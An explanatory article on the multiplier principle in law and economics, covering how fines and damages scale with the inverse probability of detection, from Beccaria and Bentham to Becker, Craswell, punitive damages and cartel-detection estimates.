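# Scaling penalties by the inverse probability of detection

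## Why unpunished harm weakens a penalty

The multiplier principle is a rule in the economics of law for setting fines and damages when some offenders escape. Under this rule, the penalty equals the harm an act causes divided by the probability that the offender will have to pay. If offenders pay for one harmful act in four, the penalty for that act should be four times the harm. The rule goes back to eighteenth-century writing on criminal punishment, and a 1968 essay established it in modern economics. Some American judges have since used it to explain punitive damages, which are damages beyond those needed to compensate the victim.

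The legal scholar Richard Craswell points out in *Deterrence and Damages* (1999) that actual law mostly uses cruder rules than scaling each penalty by the inverse probability of detection. In most civil suits, courts award only compensation. American antitrust law triples damages for every defendant, and traffic codes tend to set a flat fine for running a stop sign.

Craswell illustrates the case for multiplying with an example. A firm's operations carry a 1% risk of leaking toxic waste, and a leak would do $6 million of damage, so the operations cost other people $60,000 on average. The firm could alter its plant so that a leak would do only $5 million of damage. The risk would still be 1%, so the average cost would fall to $50,000. The alteration is therefore worth $10,000 to society, and the firm ought to make it if it costs less than that.

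The same numbers apply to a firm that always pays for its leaks. Altering the plant cuts its expected bill by $10,000, so it will spend up to $10,000 on the alteration.

Now suppose that after a leak there is only a 25% chance that the firm ends up paying. Its expected bill is 1% of 25% of $6 million, or $15,000, without the alteration and $12,500 with it. The alteration therefore saves the firm $2,500, although it is worth $10,000 to society as a whole. If it costs $6,000, the firm would lose $3,500 by making it and so leaves the plant as it is, even though society would gain $4,000. Quadrupling the damages to $24 million for the larger leak and $20 million for the smaller one brings the firm's expected saving back to $10,000.

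| | Expected bill, plant unaltered | Expected bill, plant altered | What the firm saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm always pays for the harm | $60,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| 25% chance of paying for the harm | $15,000 | $12,500 | $2,500 |
| 25% chance of paying four times the harm | $60,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 |

The harm, *h*, is the monetary loss that an act causes others. The probability of punishment, *p*, is the chance that a harmful act leads to a penalty. The penalty, *F*, is the sum that a punished offender pays, whether as a fine to the state or as damages to a victim (the payer's incentive is much the same either way). The expected penalty, *p* times *F*, is the average sum an offender pays per harmful act, including acts that go unpunished. The multiplier is *F* divided by *h*. For the larger leak, *h* is $6 million, *p* is 0.25 and the multiplier is 4, so *F* is $24 million and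 the expected penalty is $6 million, equal to the harm.

The example assumes that the chance of paying stays at 25% whether or not the firm alters its plant. Much of Craswell's article is about what happens when that chance changes with the firm's behaviour. The firm's choice also depends on its own belief about *p* rather than the true figure.

### What goes into the probability of punishment

The probability *p* should cover every step between the offence and the payment of a penalty, not just getting caught. Beccaria and Bentham, the earliest writers on the subject, read *p* as the chance of getting caught, and so do most modern textbook examples. Craswell lists what has to happen before an offender pays: someone detects the offence, a victim or a prosecutor decides to bring a case, a court finds the defendant liable, and the court sets an amount. For harms that are hard to see, it helps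 to divide detection into smaller steps: somebody has to notice that something happened, recognise it as a harm and not as bad luck, and trace it to whoever caused it.

These chances multiply, each one taken among the cases that survived the step before. Suppose that people notice half of all leaks and recognise them for what they are. Suppose investigators trace half of those to the right firm, and that 40% of the traced cases end in payment, because someone pursues the case and proves it. Then

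*p* = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1.

None of those figures looks hopeless on its own, but together they mean the firm pays nothing for nine leaks in ten, so the multiplier has to be 10. A leak that does $6 million of harm would require a $60 million penalty.

Officials are likely to make the mistake of basing the multiplier on the last step alone, because courts keep good records of the cases that reach them and none of the cases that don't. An official who saw that 40% of traced cases end in payment and set the multiplier at 2.5 would collect $15 million for the $6 million leak from each violator who pays. The expected penalty would be $1.5 million, a quarter of the harm.

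Different kinds of harm escape punishment at different stages of enforcement. Whether a speeding driver gets a ticket depends mostly on whether a police officer happens to be there. When toxic waste leaks, the leak may be obvious but it may be hard to tell whose waste it was. The victim of a broken contract knows who broke it, which is one reason the law can leave contracts to private suits. Polinsky and Shavell (2005) argue in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* that the state has a stronger case for enforcing the law itself where victims cannot easily identify who injured them. Later in the process, prosecutors have limited budgets and favour serious cases, and people with small losses often find that a lawyer would cost more than the suit could bring in. Even under strict liability, where defendants pay for the harm however careful they were, the plaintiff must still show that the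 defendant's activity caused the injury.

*p* can be low even for acts that everybody recognises as crimes. Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), a reprint of his 1968 essay, tabulates figures for seven major felonies in the United States in 1960. Findings of guilt came to about 15% of the offences known to the authorities. For burglary the figure was 13%, which would make the multiplier nearly eight. Becker warns that the numbers contain large errors. They also leave out unreported offences, so the true probability was presumably lower still.

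### From Beccaria to Becker

In the 1760s, the Milanese jurist Cesare Beccaria expressed a loose form of the idea that punishment must make up for its own uncertainty. He argued in *Of Crimes and Punishments* that a punishment works if its evil exceeds the good the offender expects from the crime, with the certainty of punishment included in the calculation. He called any severity beyond that point "superfluous, and therefore tyrannical".

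Beccaria is an unusual source for a rule that raises penalties, because he argues in the chapter for mild punishments. His main claim is that a small but certain punishment makes a stronger impression than a terrible one the offender hopes to escape. He also saw that severity has a limit, since a human body can suffer only so much, however great the crime.

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded utilitarianism, turned this idea into a rule. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he wrote that punishment must become more severe in proportion to its uncertainty, and more severe still if it comes late. He gave a numerical example in *The Rationale of Punishment*. If a crime brings in £10 and the chance of punishment is one in two, the offender treats a £10 punishment like a certain loss of £5. The punishment must therefore rise to £20 to match the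 profit.

Bentham gave a second reason to multiply punishments, which applies to habitual offenders. A coiner convicted over a single false coin has probably passed many others, and if the punishment reflects only that coin, the trade as a whole remains profitable. The punishment should therefore outweigh the profit from the whole run of likely offences. Bentham lists this as a separate rule, but it overlaps with scaling by the probability of detection. If a coiner is caught one time in ten and the punishment is multiplied by ten each time, it already accounts for the nine coins that went undetected. Increasing it again to cover those nine would count them twice.

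Polinsky and Shavell (1998) credit Bentham with essentially the modern formula in their encyclopedia entry *Public Enforcement of Law*. That is fair for the division by *p*, but Bentham's £10 example divides the offender's profit where the modern rule divides the victim's loss, so the two penalties have different purposes.

### Pricing an act and stopping it

Polinsky and Shavell illustrate the modern version with an act that does $1,000 of harm and has a 25% chance of being punished. The right fine is $4,000, because the expected penalty then equals the $1,000 harm. Someone who would gain $600 from the act will be deterred, while someone who would gain $1,500 will go ahead, which on this theory is the correct outcome. Economists use the term optimal deterrence for incentives that stop an act if and only if its harm exceeds its benefit.

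Letting people do harm if they profit enough from it makes more sense for ordinary business activities, such as polluting, building and transporting, than for assault, where it is perverse. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a firm that can either discharge a pollutant or haul it to a disposal site. If the discharge would do $1,000 of damage and hauling would cost $50,000, a rule that forces the firm to haul wastes $49,000.

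Bentham's arithmetic in the £10 example has a different aim, which is to prevent the crime altogether. Suppose the offender still gains £10 and has a one-in-two chance of being punished, but the act does only £4 of harm. The multiplier principle sets the penalty at £8, so the expected penalty is £4 and the offender goes ahead. A penalty scaled to profit has to exceed £20 to deter him. If the harm is £50, the multiplier principle gives the higher penalty, £100, which is far more than is needed to deter this offender. *Income-Dependent Punitive Damages* (Perry and Kantorowicz-Reznichenko, 2018) distinguishes optimal deterrence, which makes the wrongdoer bear the harm, from "absolute deterrence", which takes away the gain.

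The right aim depends on whether the offender's gain should count. The standard theory counts it, but some economists object that the pleasure or profit from a wrongful act should be left out. Polinsky and Shavell accept that if this objection is right, society would want more deterrence than the rule provides, possibly complete deterrence.

In practice the disagreement matters less than it might seem. Becker shows that if every instance of an offence does more harm than it brings in gain, and if catching and punishing offenders costs nothing, then minimising society's loss and eliminating the offence require the same policy. The two aims differ only for offences whose gain sometimes exceeds their harm. Another practical argument for basing the penalty on harm is that, under strict liability, the enforcer never has to find out what the offender gained. A penalty scaled to profit requires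 that figure, which offenders have a strong incentive to hide.

Bentham wanted punishment to limit harm as well as to stop acts outright. Under another of his rules, every part of the mischief should carry its own punishment. If stealing ten shillings brings no more punishment than stealing five, he observed, the thief goes unpunished for the second five. The same reasoning applies to the firm with the leaking plant. It will have some risk of a leak whatever it does, but the law can influence whether the leak does $6 million of damage or $5 million.

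After Bentham, economists largely neglected the subject until Gary Becker's 1968 essay, which he called a resurrection and modernisation of Beccaria and Bentham. Becker defined *p* as the share of all offences that end in conviction. He wrote down society's total loss from crime (the net damage, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the cost of the punishments themselves) and looked for the policy that minimises it. His major addition was to treat *p*, which Bentham had taken as given, as something society chooses and pays for.

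Becker explains in a footnote that Bentham's rule, that less certain punishments should be more severe, is correct if the probability of conviction, *p*, is fixed. If society sets both *p* and the severity of punishment, they often rise together, because it is worth spending more to catch murderers than car thieves and also worth punishing murderers more. In the 1960 figures, more serious felonies tended to have higher conviction rates and longer prison terms. The multiplier principle therefore only covers how large a penalty should be, given how often the harm goes unpunished.

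### A party that weighs expected costs

This reasoning assumes that the party to be deterred compares its potential gain with *p* times *F* and acts on the comparison. Critics already objected in Bentham's day that people driven by passion do not calculate. Bentham replied that "all men calculate", some less exactly than others, and he did not exempt even madmen. His better point was that people calculate most when they are driven by the desire for money, so the rule should work best on offences committed for profit. Becker assumes only that offenders respond to costs and benefits as people do in other choices, not that they have perfect knowledge or calculate at lightning speed.

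The multiplier sets the right penalty only if offenders respond to the average cost, so that a 25% chance of losing $4,000 weighs exactly as much as a certain loss of $1,000. Economists call such offenders risk neutral. The evidence Becker cites on the seven felonies suggests that criminals are not, because offences usually fell more when the chance of conviction rose than when the punishment rose by the same proportion. Becker took this as a sign that offenders like risk, while Beccaria would have said that they hope to get away with it. On either explanation, a quadrupled punishment imposed one time in four would deter them less than a certain punishment of the original size. For someone who dislikes risk, a fine of less than four times the harm would be enough.

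The party may be a person, a company or an AI system, as long as a higher expected penalty changes what it does. A company, as in the leak example, is probably closer than a burglar to the calculating person Bentham described.

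## How the multiplied penalty is calculated

In their survey of law enforcement, Polinsky and Shavell give a short calculation of the right penalty for a party that compares its gain with the expected penalty. In their model, many people can commit an act that does harm *h* to others. The harm is the same whoever commits the act, but the gain, *g*, varies from person to person. Anyone who commits the act has a probability *p* of having to pay a penalty *F*.

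A person who commits the act gains *g* for certain and faces an expected penalty of *pF*, so the act is worthwhile only if *g* is greater than *pF*. Everyone whose gain is above this cut-off commits the act, and everyone else refrains. The state can move the cut-off by changing *F*.

To find the best cut-off, Polinsky and Shavell measure social welfare, *W*, as the gains from the acts people commit minus the harm those acts do. The penalty itself drops out of the sum, because it only moves money from one pocket to another. If *z*(*g*) is the density of people with a gain of *g*, then

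*W* = ∫ (*g* − *h*) *z*(*g*) d*g*, taken over every *g* above *pF*.

An act adds to welfare when its gain exceeds the harm *h* and subtracts from welfare when its gain is smaller. The best cut-off is therefore *h*, which allows every act that adds to welfare and deters every act that subtracts. The expected penalty *pF* sets the cut-off, so *pF* = *h*, or *F* = *h*/*p*. Calculus gives the same answer, because a small increase in *F* changes welfare at the rate *p*(*h* − *pF*)*z*(*pF*), which is positive while the expected penalty is below the harm and negative once it is above.

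In the earlier example, an act does $1,000 of harm and has a 25% chance of being punished. A penalty of $2,000 puts the cut-off at $500, so someone who would gain $700 goes ahead and leaves society $300 worse off. A penalty of $8,000 puts the cut-off at $2,000, so someone who would gain $1,800 holds back and society forgoes a net gain of $800. A penalty of $4,000 avoids both mistakes because it puts the cut-off at $1,000, which equals the harm. If the act only creates a risk of harm, *h* is the average harm.

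### What the formula takes for granted

The derivation assumes that offenders are risk neutral and can pay the fine. If they dislike risk, the best fine for a given *p* tends to be below *h*/*p*, because they are easier to deter and because bearing the risk of a heavy but rare penalty itself makes them worse off. If *h*/*p* is more than they own, the best available fine takes everything they have and still deters too little.

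The formula also assumes that courts never penalise innocent people. Suppose courts wrongly penalise 5% of the people who refrain from the act, and penalise 25% of those who commit it. Refraining then costs 0.05*F* on average, so committing the act adds only 0.20*F* to a person's expected penalty, and the multiplier has to be five instead of four. The larger penalty restores the incentive to refrain, but some innocent people also pay it, which gives people a reason to avoid lawful activities in which courts make such mistakes.

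The most troublesome assumption is that *p* is known and fixed. The court has to know *p* to set the penalty, and offenders have to believe the same figure. But *p* can change with the state's spending on enforcement, the offender's conduct and the size of the penalty. If the state also chooses its spending, Becker's reasoning points towards very high fines and rare punishment. Even when spending is fixed, the effects of the offender's conduct and the size of the penalty on *p* make the calculation unreliable, and most criticism of the formula concerns these two effects.

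### Paying for all harm or only for fault

The derivation above assumes strict liability. Under a fault rule, a person owes the penalty only if their conduct fell short of some standard. Under the best standard in Polinsky and Shavell's model, people are at fault when their gain was smaller than the harm. A penalty of *h*/*p* then deters everyone it should, but so does any larger penalty, since people whose gain exceeds the harm never pay.

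In Craswell's example of the leaking plant, the alteration is worth $10,000 to society. Suppose a court that never errs finds the firm at fault if it could have made the alteration for less than $10,000 and did not. If the firm is at fault, it has a 25% chance of paying, and its expected bill is $15,000. Altering the plant would eliminate that whole bill for less than $10,000, so the firm will make any alteration the standard requires, even without a multiplier.

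Any penalty of $4 million or more would work, because 1% of 25% of $4 million is $10,000, which is less than the harm. A penalty of $400 million would work equally well, since a firm that meets the standard never has to pay it.

The drawback is that the court has to work out what the alteration would have cost, which it doesn't have to do under strict liability. Fault rules also do little to control how much of an activity takes place. A court can judge whether a company's drivers drove carefully, but it will rarely ask whether the company needed to send out so many vans. Strict liability with the right multiplier makes the company take into account the average harm from every trip.

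Courts sometimes penalise careful firms and clear careless ones, so every increase in the penalty puts more pressure on all firms, including those that already take enough care. Craswell describes a way to avoid this, which he takes from the legal scholar Robert Cooter. Very large penalties are reserved for conduct, such as reckless disregard for safety, that no court could confuse with reasonable care. Cooter calls these penalties "sanctions", and they only need to be large enough. He calls penalties set by the multiplier principle "prices", which have to be set at the right amount.

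Economists classify a rule as fault rather than strict liability if liability depends on falling short of a standard, even if lawyers label it differently. Craswell points out that pollution limits and fraud law are both fault rules in this sense. So is much of the "strict" liability of manufacturers, since a court has to decide whether a product's design was unreasonably dangerous.

### Punitive damages and the harms that escaped

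A state agency can set a fine at *h*/*p* directly, but a civil court starts from compensation and has to justify any additional damages. *Punitive Damages* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) argues that, for deterrence, a court should ordinarily award punitive damages if and only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. If injurers are always held liable, compensation already equals the harm, and adding to it deters too much.

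The economist John Yun separates the two parts of the award in a working paper written at the Federal Trade Commission, the American competition and consumer-protection agency. As Yun (2001), in *Publicity and the Optimal Punitive Damage Multiplier*, sets it out, the total splits into

*h*/*p* = *h* + *h*(1 − *p*)/*p*,

where *h* is the compensation and the rest is punitive damages. For the $6 million leak and a 25% chance of paying, the total of $24 million consists of $6 million in compensation and $18 million in punitive damages. There is a simple way to read the second figure. For every leak that the firm pays for, three escape, and $18 million is the harm done by those three.

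The multiplier here is four, but punitive damages are three times compensation. Yun calls the smaller number the "punitive multiplier," so the two ratios are easy to confuse.

The probability *p* is the chance of having to pay as it stood when the firm chose its precautions. A defendant's being caught does not mean that *p* was high. Craswell warns against defining the group used to estimate *p* too narrowly, for example as firms that happened to leave behind the evidence that convicted them. Those firms' chance of paying is 100%, so courts using that definition would never multiply the penalty.

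This formula does not include the outrageousness of the defendant's conduct, which puts it at odds with American law. Calandrillo (2010), in *Penalizing Punitive Damages*, would award punitive damages even for quite ordinary conduct if the injurer might have escaped liability, and he rejects the Supreme Court's rough ceiling of ten times compensation. The Court, by contrast, has "all but rejected" deterrence in favour of retribution, according to Sharkey (2013) in *Economic Analysis of Punitive Damages*. Polinsky and Shavell allow one deterrence argument unrelated to escape, which is that punitive damages may be needed to strip people of gains from malicious acts if society gives those gains no weight.

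There is little evidence that punitive damages deter in practice. Viscusi (1998), in *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations*, compared American states with and without them on accident rates, chemical spills, medical malpractice injuries and other measures, and found no significant effect. This is a serious problem for punitive damages as courts award them, but it is weaker evidence against the formula, which courts were not using.

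### When safer conduct lowers the chance of paying

Craswell's main objection to the multiplier principle is that the chance of paying is seldom fixed, unlike in the original leak example, because firms that behave better are also less likely to be penalised. Suppose the chance is still 25% for a leak from the unaltered plant but only 10% for a leak from the altered one. If damages equal the harm, the firm expects to pay $15,000 without the alteration and $5,000 with it (1% of 10% of $5 million). Altering the plant saves the firm $10,000, which is exactly what the alteration is worth to society, so the incentive is right without any multiplier.

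Now suppose a court multiplies all damages by four. The firm's expected bill is then $60,000 without the alteration and $20,000 with it, so the firm would spend up to $40,000 on an alteration worth $10,000. It could therefore overspend on the alteration, even though the multiplier looks about right for the unaltered plant and too lenient for the altered one.

A low *p* shrinks the firm's bills and weakens its incentive to improve, but a *p* that falls as the firm improves gives it an extra reward for improving. The firm's decision depends only on the difference between its two bills. Craswell picked the 10% figure to make the two effects cancel. If the chance of paying fell only to 20%, improving would save the firm $5,000 under plain compensation, which is too little. If it fell to 5%, the saving would be $12,500, and even plain compensation would deter too much.

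How far *p* falls depends on where in the process offenders escape. The chance of detection may be the same for serious and minor offenses, as with speeding, or slightly higher for serious ones, if investigators search longer for the source of a big leak than a small one. Prosecutions and lawsuits are usually more likely in serious cases. Under a fault rule, a firm that took almost enough care has a much better chance of winning at trial than one that took none.

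Courts can produce the same effect when they measure the loss. Craswell imagines that each firm has a 25% chance of having to pay, and that the court resolves every doubt in the careful firm's favor. The court charges the careless firm $5 million for its $6 million leak and the careful firm $1 million for its $5 million leak. Both firms pay far less than the harm they do, but the alteration still saves exactly $10,000.

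Craswell regards a falling *p* as the normal case. He concedes that the traditional formula holds up best when offenders escape only because nobody detects them, and when detection is a matter of luck. So his objection has least force for harms that are hard to observe, provided that safer conduct doesn't make them harder still to observe. (Some offenders with a lot to hide will also work harder at hiding it, which pushes *p* in the other direction.)

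### Three ways of setting the penalty

A court can fix the formula by recalculating the multiplier for each defendant. The firm with the unaltered plant gets a multiplier of four and pays $24 million if caught. The firm with the altered plant, which has only a 10% chance of paying, gets a multiplier of ten and pays $50 million. Their expected payments are $60,000 and $50,000, so the alteration saves $10,000, as it should. Craswell compares the higher multiplier to a tax on improvement that cancels the extra reward from a lower chance of paying.

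Legal systems use cruder rules, either a single multiplier such as treble damages or a single fixed fine. These can also give the firm the right incentive to alter its plant, but the right multiplier or fine is different in each case. The table extends Craswell's figures for the leak example.

| Chance of paying: unaltered, altered | Penalty of *h*/*p*: unaltered, altered | Best single multiplier | Best single fine |
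|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25% | $24m, $20m | 4 | None works |
| 25%, 24% | $24m, $20.8m | 3.3 | $100m |
| 25%, 20% | $24m, $25m | 2 | $20m |
| 25%, 10% | $24m, $50m | 1 | $6.7m |
| 25%, 5% | $24m, $100m | 0.8 | $5m |

A single multiplier should never be higher than the case-by-case one, and it should usually be lower. It gives defendants the whole reward for a falling *p* without the tax, so it must be smaller to keep the incentive from becoming too strong. In the bottom row it is below one, so firms that are caught should pay less than the harm they cause, even though most firms escape.

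A fixed fine may have to be higher or lower than *h*/*p*. A firm that pays the same sum for a $5 million leak as for a $6 million leak doesn't get a smaller fine by reducing the damage, so its only incentive is the lower chance of paying. If that chance hardly falls, the fine has to be enormous, as in the second row, but if it falls steeply, a fine well below *h*/*p* is enough.

The general formulas show where these numbers come from. Let *h* and *p* both depend on how much care the firm takes, and let *h*′ and *p*′ be the rates at which they change when care is at its best level. Under a single multiplier *m*, the firm's expected penalty is *m* times *p* times *h*. For the right incentive it must change at the same rate as the harm itself, which gives

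*m* = *h*′ / (*ph*′ + *hp*′).

If *p* does not respond to care, *p*′ is zero and the formula reduces to the usual 1/*p*. For a fixed fine, the expected penalty is *pF*, and the same condition gives *F* = *h*′/*p*′. No fine satisfies this condition when *p*′ is zero, so the top row of the table has none.

On the traditional view, treble damages are right only if violators pay for one violation in three. In the leak example, however, the best single multiplier falls from four to three if the alteration lowers the chance of paying from 25% to about 23.3%. This doesn't prove that trebling is correct for antitrust law, since nobody derived the figure this way, but it does mean that a critic can't show trebling is too low just by showing that most cartels escape.

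The case-by-case multiplier is the easiest to calculate. A court needs to estimate the harm and this defendant's chance of having to pay. Rough estimates are good enough as long as they are not biased in one direction, because the defendant responds to the average. Setting a single multiplier also requires knowing what the harm and the chance of paying would have been if the conduct had been slightly better or worse. A fixed fine requires only the rates at which the harm and the chance of paying change with the conduct, but those rates are hypothetical and hard to observe.

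A legislature or an agency can set a single multiplier or a fine once, commission statistics for the purpose and adjust the number later. But it has to sort violations into classes in advance, and industries will lobby over the result. When courts calculate a multiplier in every case, each percentage point of *p* becomes worth litigating. If the harm is $5 million, a defendant who persuades the court that *p* was 25% rather than 20% cuts the award from $25 million to $20 million. That $5 million saving is as much as the defendant would save by winning the entire case in a system without multipliers.

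Case-by-case multipliers also look unjust. The firm that altered its plant pays $50 million, while the firm that left its plant unchanged pays $24 million. The careless firm has the larger expected bill, but a newspaper reader will see only the two awards.

The alteration example leaves out a consideration that favours case-by-case multipliers. When the chance of paying falls to 10% and courts award compensation with no multiplier, the firm with the altered plant expects to pay $5,000 for operations that cost other people $50,000. It has the right incentive to alter the plant but far too little incentive to consider whether to run it at all. Under strict liability, only the case-by-case multiplier corrects both decisions in general. Craswell accepts this, and tentatively recommends that multiplier where the amount of an activity matters as much as the care taken in it. His claim that the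 multiplier principle is "sufficient but not necessary" is convincing for decisions about care, but much less so for decisions about the amount of activity.

### Larger awards bring more lawsuits

Hylton and Miceli (2005), in *Should Tort Damages Be Multiplied?*, let the award itself change *p*, whereas Craswell lets the defendant's conduct change it. In their model, victims know who injured them, but some don't sue because suing costs more than they would collect. Those costs include lawyers' fees, lost time, stress and damage to relationships, such as the one between an employee and an employer. A multiplier makes more suits worth bringing. If one victim in ten sues at first and a court multiplies damages by ten, all ten may sue, and the injurer then pays ten times the harm.

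The simple formula can be far off. Suppose an accident injures ten people, one of whom loses $11,000 while the other nine lose $1,000 each, for a total of $20,000. Suing costs each victim $2,500, so without a multiplier only the first victim sues. Because one victim in ten sues, the formula gives a multiplier of ten. But with that multiplier, each of the others can collect $10,000 by spending $2,500, so everybody sues and the injurer owes $200,000.

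Hylton and Miceli's formula for the multiplier that achieves full deterrence divides all the victims' losses, plus the legal costs of those who sue, by the losses of those who sue. In this example, that is $22,500 divided by $11,000, or about two. With this multiplier, the nine still don't sue, and the injurer pays for all the victims' losses and the legal costs of those who do. The multiplier is small partly because the people who don't sue have small losses. Finding it generally takes some trial and error, because changing the multiplier can change who sues.

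They also question whether full deterrence is worth its cost. In one of their examples, an injurer can spend $20 on care to cut the chance of a $100 injury from 75% to 25%, and a lawsuit costs each side $61. If victims can sue, the injurer takes care, and the expected total cost to society is $20 plus 25% of $222 in injury and legal costs, or $75.50. If nobody can sue, the injurer takes no care, and the total is 75% of $100, or $75, which is 50 cents less. Hylton and Miceli prove that in their model the multiplier that minimises total costs is always lower than the one that deters fully. They acknowledge that the lower multiplier reduces costs partly by letting some injurers harm people without paying, which someone who thinks the law exists to correct wrongs would not accept.

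One estimate puts the full-deterrence multiplier for the American tort system, the body of law that covers accidents and other civil injuries, at about two. The simple formula would give at least ten, because only about one injury in ten leads to an attempt to collect. The estimate uses figures from 1986 and 1991 studies by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. In those figures, the monetary cost of nonfatal accidents and victims' legal costs total $184 billion a year, and victims receive $68 billion through lawsuits, quick settlements and workers' compensation. The ratio is 2.7 under the existing multiplier of one, so the right multiplier lies somewhere between one and 2.7, and the estimate of two is roughly the midpoint.

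That estimate is shaky. The theory gives no reason to choose the midpoint, and leaving out the $45 billion in settlements and workers' compensation raises it to 4.5. The accident total presumably also includes many injuries that were nobody else's fault. Even so, the share of victims who sue is a poor guide to the multiplier when the size of the award affects who sues. This matters less for harms that victims don't know about, because a person who doesn't know that anyone injured them won't sue even for ten times the damages, unless the prospect of a large award leads lawyers to look for such people.

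Yun's working paper deals with victims who may learn of the harm from somebody else's verdict. In his model, a firm injures several people in the same way. Each may detect the harm and then win in court, and a win may attract publicity that makes the remaining victims more likely to detect it. In his main example there are ten victims, each with a $1,000 loss. The chance of detection is 10% at first and 40% after publicity, the chance of winning is 50%, and half of all wins attract publicity.

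If we ignore publicity, *p* is 10% of 50%, or 5%, so each successful victim should collect $20,000, a multiplier of 20. When Yun accounts for publicity, the award falls to about $15,200 and the multiplier to 15.2. The correction grows with the number of victims and the strength of the publicity. With 100 victims and a chance of detection that rises from 10% to 90%, it can reduce a multiplier of ten to about 1.35.

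Yun also considers paying victims different amounts for the same injury. In the ten-victim example, those who sue before any publicity would collect $20,000 and those who sue afterwards $5,000, which is the $1,000 loss divided by 20% (40% of 50%). There is a practical reason to do this when lawsuits are expensive, even though it seems unfair. The first person to sue alerts the other victims, and might never go to court without a larger award.

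## When nobody knows how much harm goes undetected

Applying the multiplier principle requires a value for *p*, the share of harmful acts that are penalised. An agency knows how many harmful acts it penalised but not how many escaped, so it cannot calculate *p* from its enforcement records alone.

Suppose an agency penalises 20 firms a year for secretly dumping waste. If 80 firms dumped waste, *p* is 25% and the multiplier should be 4. If 400 firms did, *p* is 5% and the multiplier should be 20. The agency's files look the same in both cases. The agency can't work out *p* from changes in its caseload over time either. Ormosi (2011), in *A tip of the iceberg?*, points out that a rise in cases against cartels (groups of firms that secretly fix prices or divide up markets) could mean the authority is catching a larger share of them, or that more firms are colluding.

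Any error in the estimate of *p* carries over to the penalty in proportion. If the true probability of detection is *p* and a court uses the estimate *q*, the penalty is *h*/*q* and the expected penalty is (*p*/*q*)*h*. When *p* is high, a small error hardly matters. An official who estimates 50% when the true figure is 52% sets the multiplier at 2 instead of 1.92. But an error of the same two percentage points, from 4% to 2%, raises the multiplier from 25 to 50. For a $6 million leak, that raises the penalty from $150 million to $300 million. The formula is therefore least reliable for harms that nearly always escape detection, which also need the largest multiplier.

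### One fine for two possible probabilities

Suppose a regulator thinks that *p* is equally likely to be 5% or 25%. The average is 15%, which gives a fine of 6.7*h*. If *p* is really 5%, the expected penalty is 0.33*h*, so offenders pay on average for only a third of the harm they cause. If *p* is really 25%, the expected penalty is 1.67*h*, and the fine also deters acts that bring in up to two-thirds more than the harm they cause. The two expected penalties average *h*, but the actual one is either too low or too high.

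Averaging the two multipliers, 20 and 4, gives 12, which is too high. A fine of 12*h* produces an expected penalty of 0.6*h* if *p* is 5% and 3*h* if *p* is 25%, and those average 1.8*h* rather than *h*. A fine only has an effect when offenders pay it, and they pay five times as often if *p* is 25%, so the multiplier of 4 should count five times as much as the multiplier of 20. Weighting them that way gives (5 × 20 + 25 × 4)/30, which is 6.7 again.

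No single fine can be right in both cases, because the expected penalty is always five times as high if *p* is 25% as it is if *p* is 5%. The regulator can only choose which mistake to risk. The table compares some fines using Polinsky and Shavell's measure of welfare, for an act whose gains are spread evenly from zero to at least five times the harm. With this spread, the loss to society grows with the square of the gap between the expected penalty and the harm.

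| Fine | Expected penalty if *p* is 5% | Expected penalty if *p* is 25% | Average loss to society (no fine = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4*h* | 0.2*h* | 1*h* | 0.32 |
| 4.6*h* | 0.23*h* | 1.15*h* | 0.31 |
| 6.7*h* | 0.33*h* | 1.67*h* | 0.44 |
| 12*h* | 0.6*h* | 3*h* | 2.08 |
| 20*h* | 1*h* | 5*h* | 8 |

The best fine here is about 4.6*h*, well below the fine based on the average probability. A fine of 12*h* is about twice as damaging as having no fine, because if *p* is 25% it deters many acts whose benefits exceed their harm.

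The ranking changes completely for acts whose gain rarely exceeds their harm. Deterring too many of these acts does society very little harm, so the regulator should plan for the low probability of detection and set the fine at 20*h*, provided that courts rarely penalise innocent people. How often the gain exceeds the harm therefore matters at least as much as the best guess at *p*.

Craswell's reassurance that courts can rely on rough estimates, as long as the errors aren't biased, also needs care. Suppose the true *p* is 15%, and courts put it at 5% in half of all cases and at 25% in the other half. Their estimates of *p* are right on average, but their multipliers average 12, and offenders face an expected penalty of 1.8*h*. The multiplier has to be right on average, and random errors in *p* push its average up.

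The regulator has the same problem if it knows that half of firms have a 5% chance of paying and half have a 25% chance, but can't tell them apart. *Optimal Sanctions When the Probability of Apprehension Varies Among Individuals* concludes that when offenders differ in this way, and the authority finds out how hard an offender was to catch only afterwards, or never, the best sanction may be lower than the maximum. This goes against Becker's case for very high fines and rare punishment.

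### What the lifespan of cartels reveals

Economists have worked hard to estimate *p* for cartels. Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*, put the chance that American federal authorities would indict a price-fixing conspiracy in a given year at 13% to 17% at most. They had no count of hidden conspiracies, so they worked from how long the known ones had lasted. If a cartel has the same chance of ending every year, that chance is one divided by its average life in years, so an average life of six years implies a one-in-six chance. Later researchers who applied the method to European cartels got about 13%.

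Harrington and Wei (2017) showed in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us About the Duration of All Cartels?* that many people had misread these figures. Cartels also end without the authorities intervening, for instance when market conditions change and collusion is no longer worthwhile for the members. In *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, Levenstein and Suslow studied more than 500 cartels that the US Department of Justice prosecuted between 1961 and 2013. They found that cartels were more likely to break up when real interest rates were high, a factor unrelated to detection.

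The average lifespan therefore gives the chance that a cartel ends for any reason. If *c* is the chance that it collapses in a given year and *d* is the chance that the authorities discover it while it is active, the chance that it ends is

1 − (1 − *c*)(1 − *d*).

Harrington and Wei estimate that a cartel has about a 17% chance of ending each year, through either detection or collapse. They base this on 224 discovered American cartels that began between 1960 and 1985 and lasted 5.8 years on average. The annual probability of detection, *d*, is therefore at most about 17%, and would be that high only if cartels never collapsed on their own.

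In the simplest version of their model, the share of cartels that the authorities ever discover is *d* divided by a cartel's yearly chance of ending. If *d* is 15%, they discover 88% of cartels and the multiplier should be about 1.1. If *d* is 2%, they discover 12% and the multiplier should be 8.5. Both values fit the observed lifespans equally well, so Harrington and Wei conclude that lifespans can't be used to estimate how many cartels escape detection.

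Some writers have also taken the estimate to mean that the authorities catch 13% to 17% of all cartels, but it is the chance of catching a cartel in a given year. A cartel that runs for six years with a 15% chance of discovery each year has a 62% chance of discovery at some point. If the penalty is based on all the harm the cartel did over its life, the multiplier should be based on the 62% chance, which makes it about 1.6. Using the yearly figure would make it 6.7.

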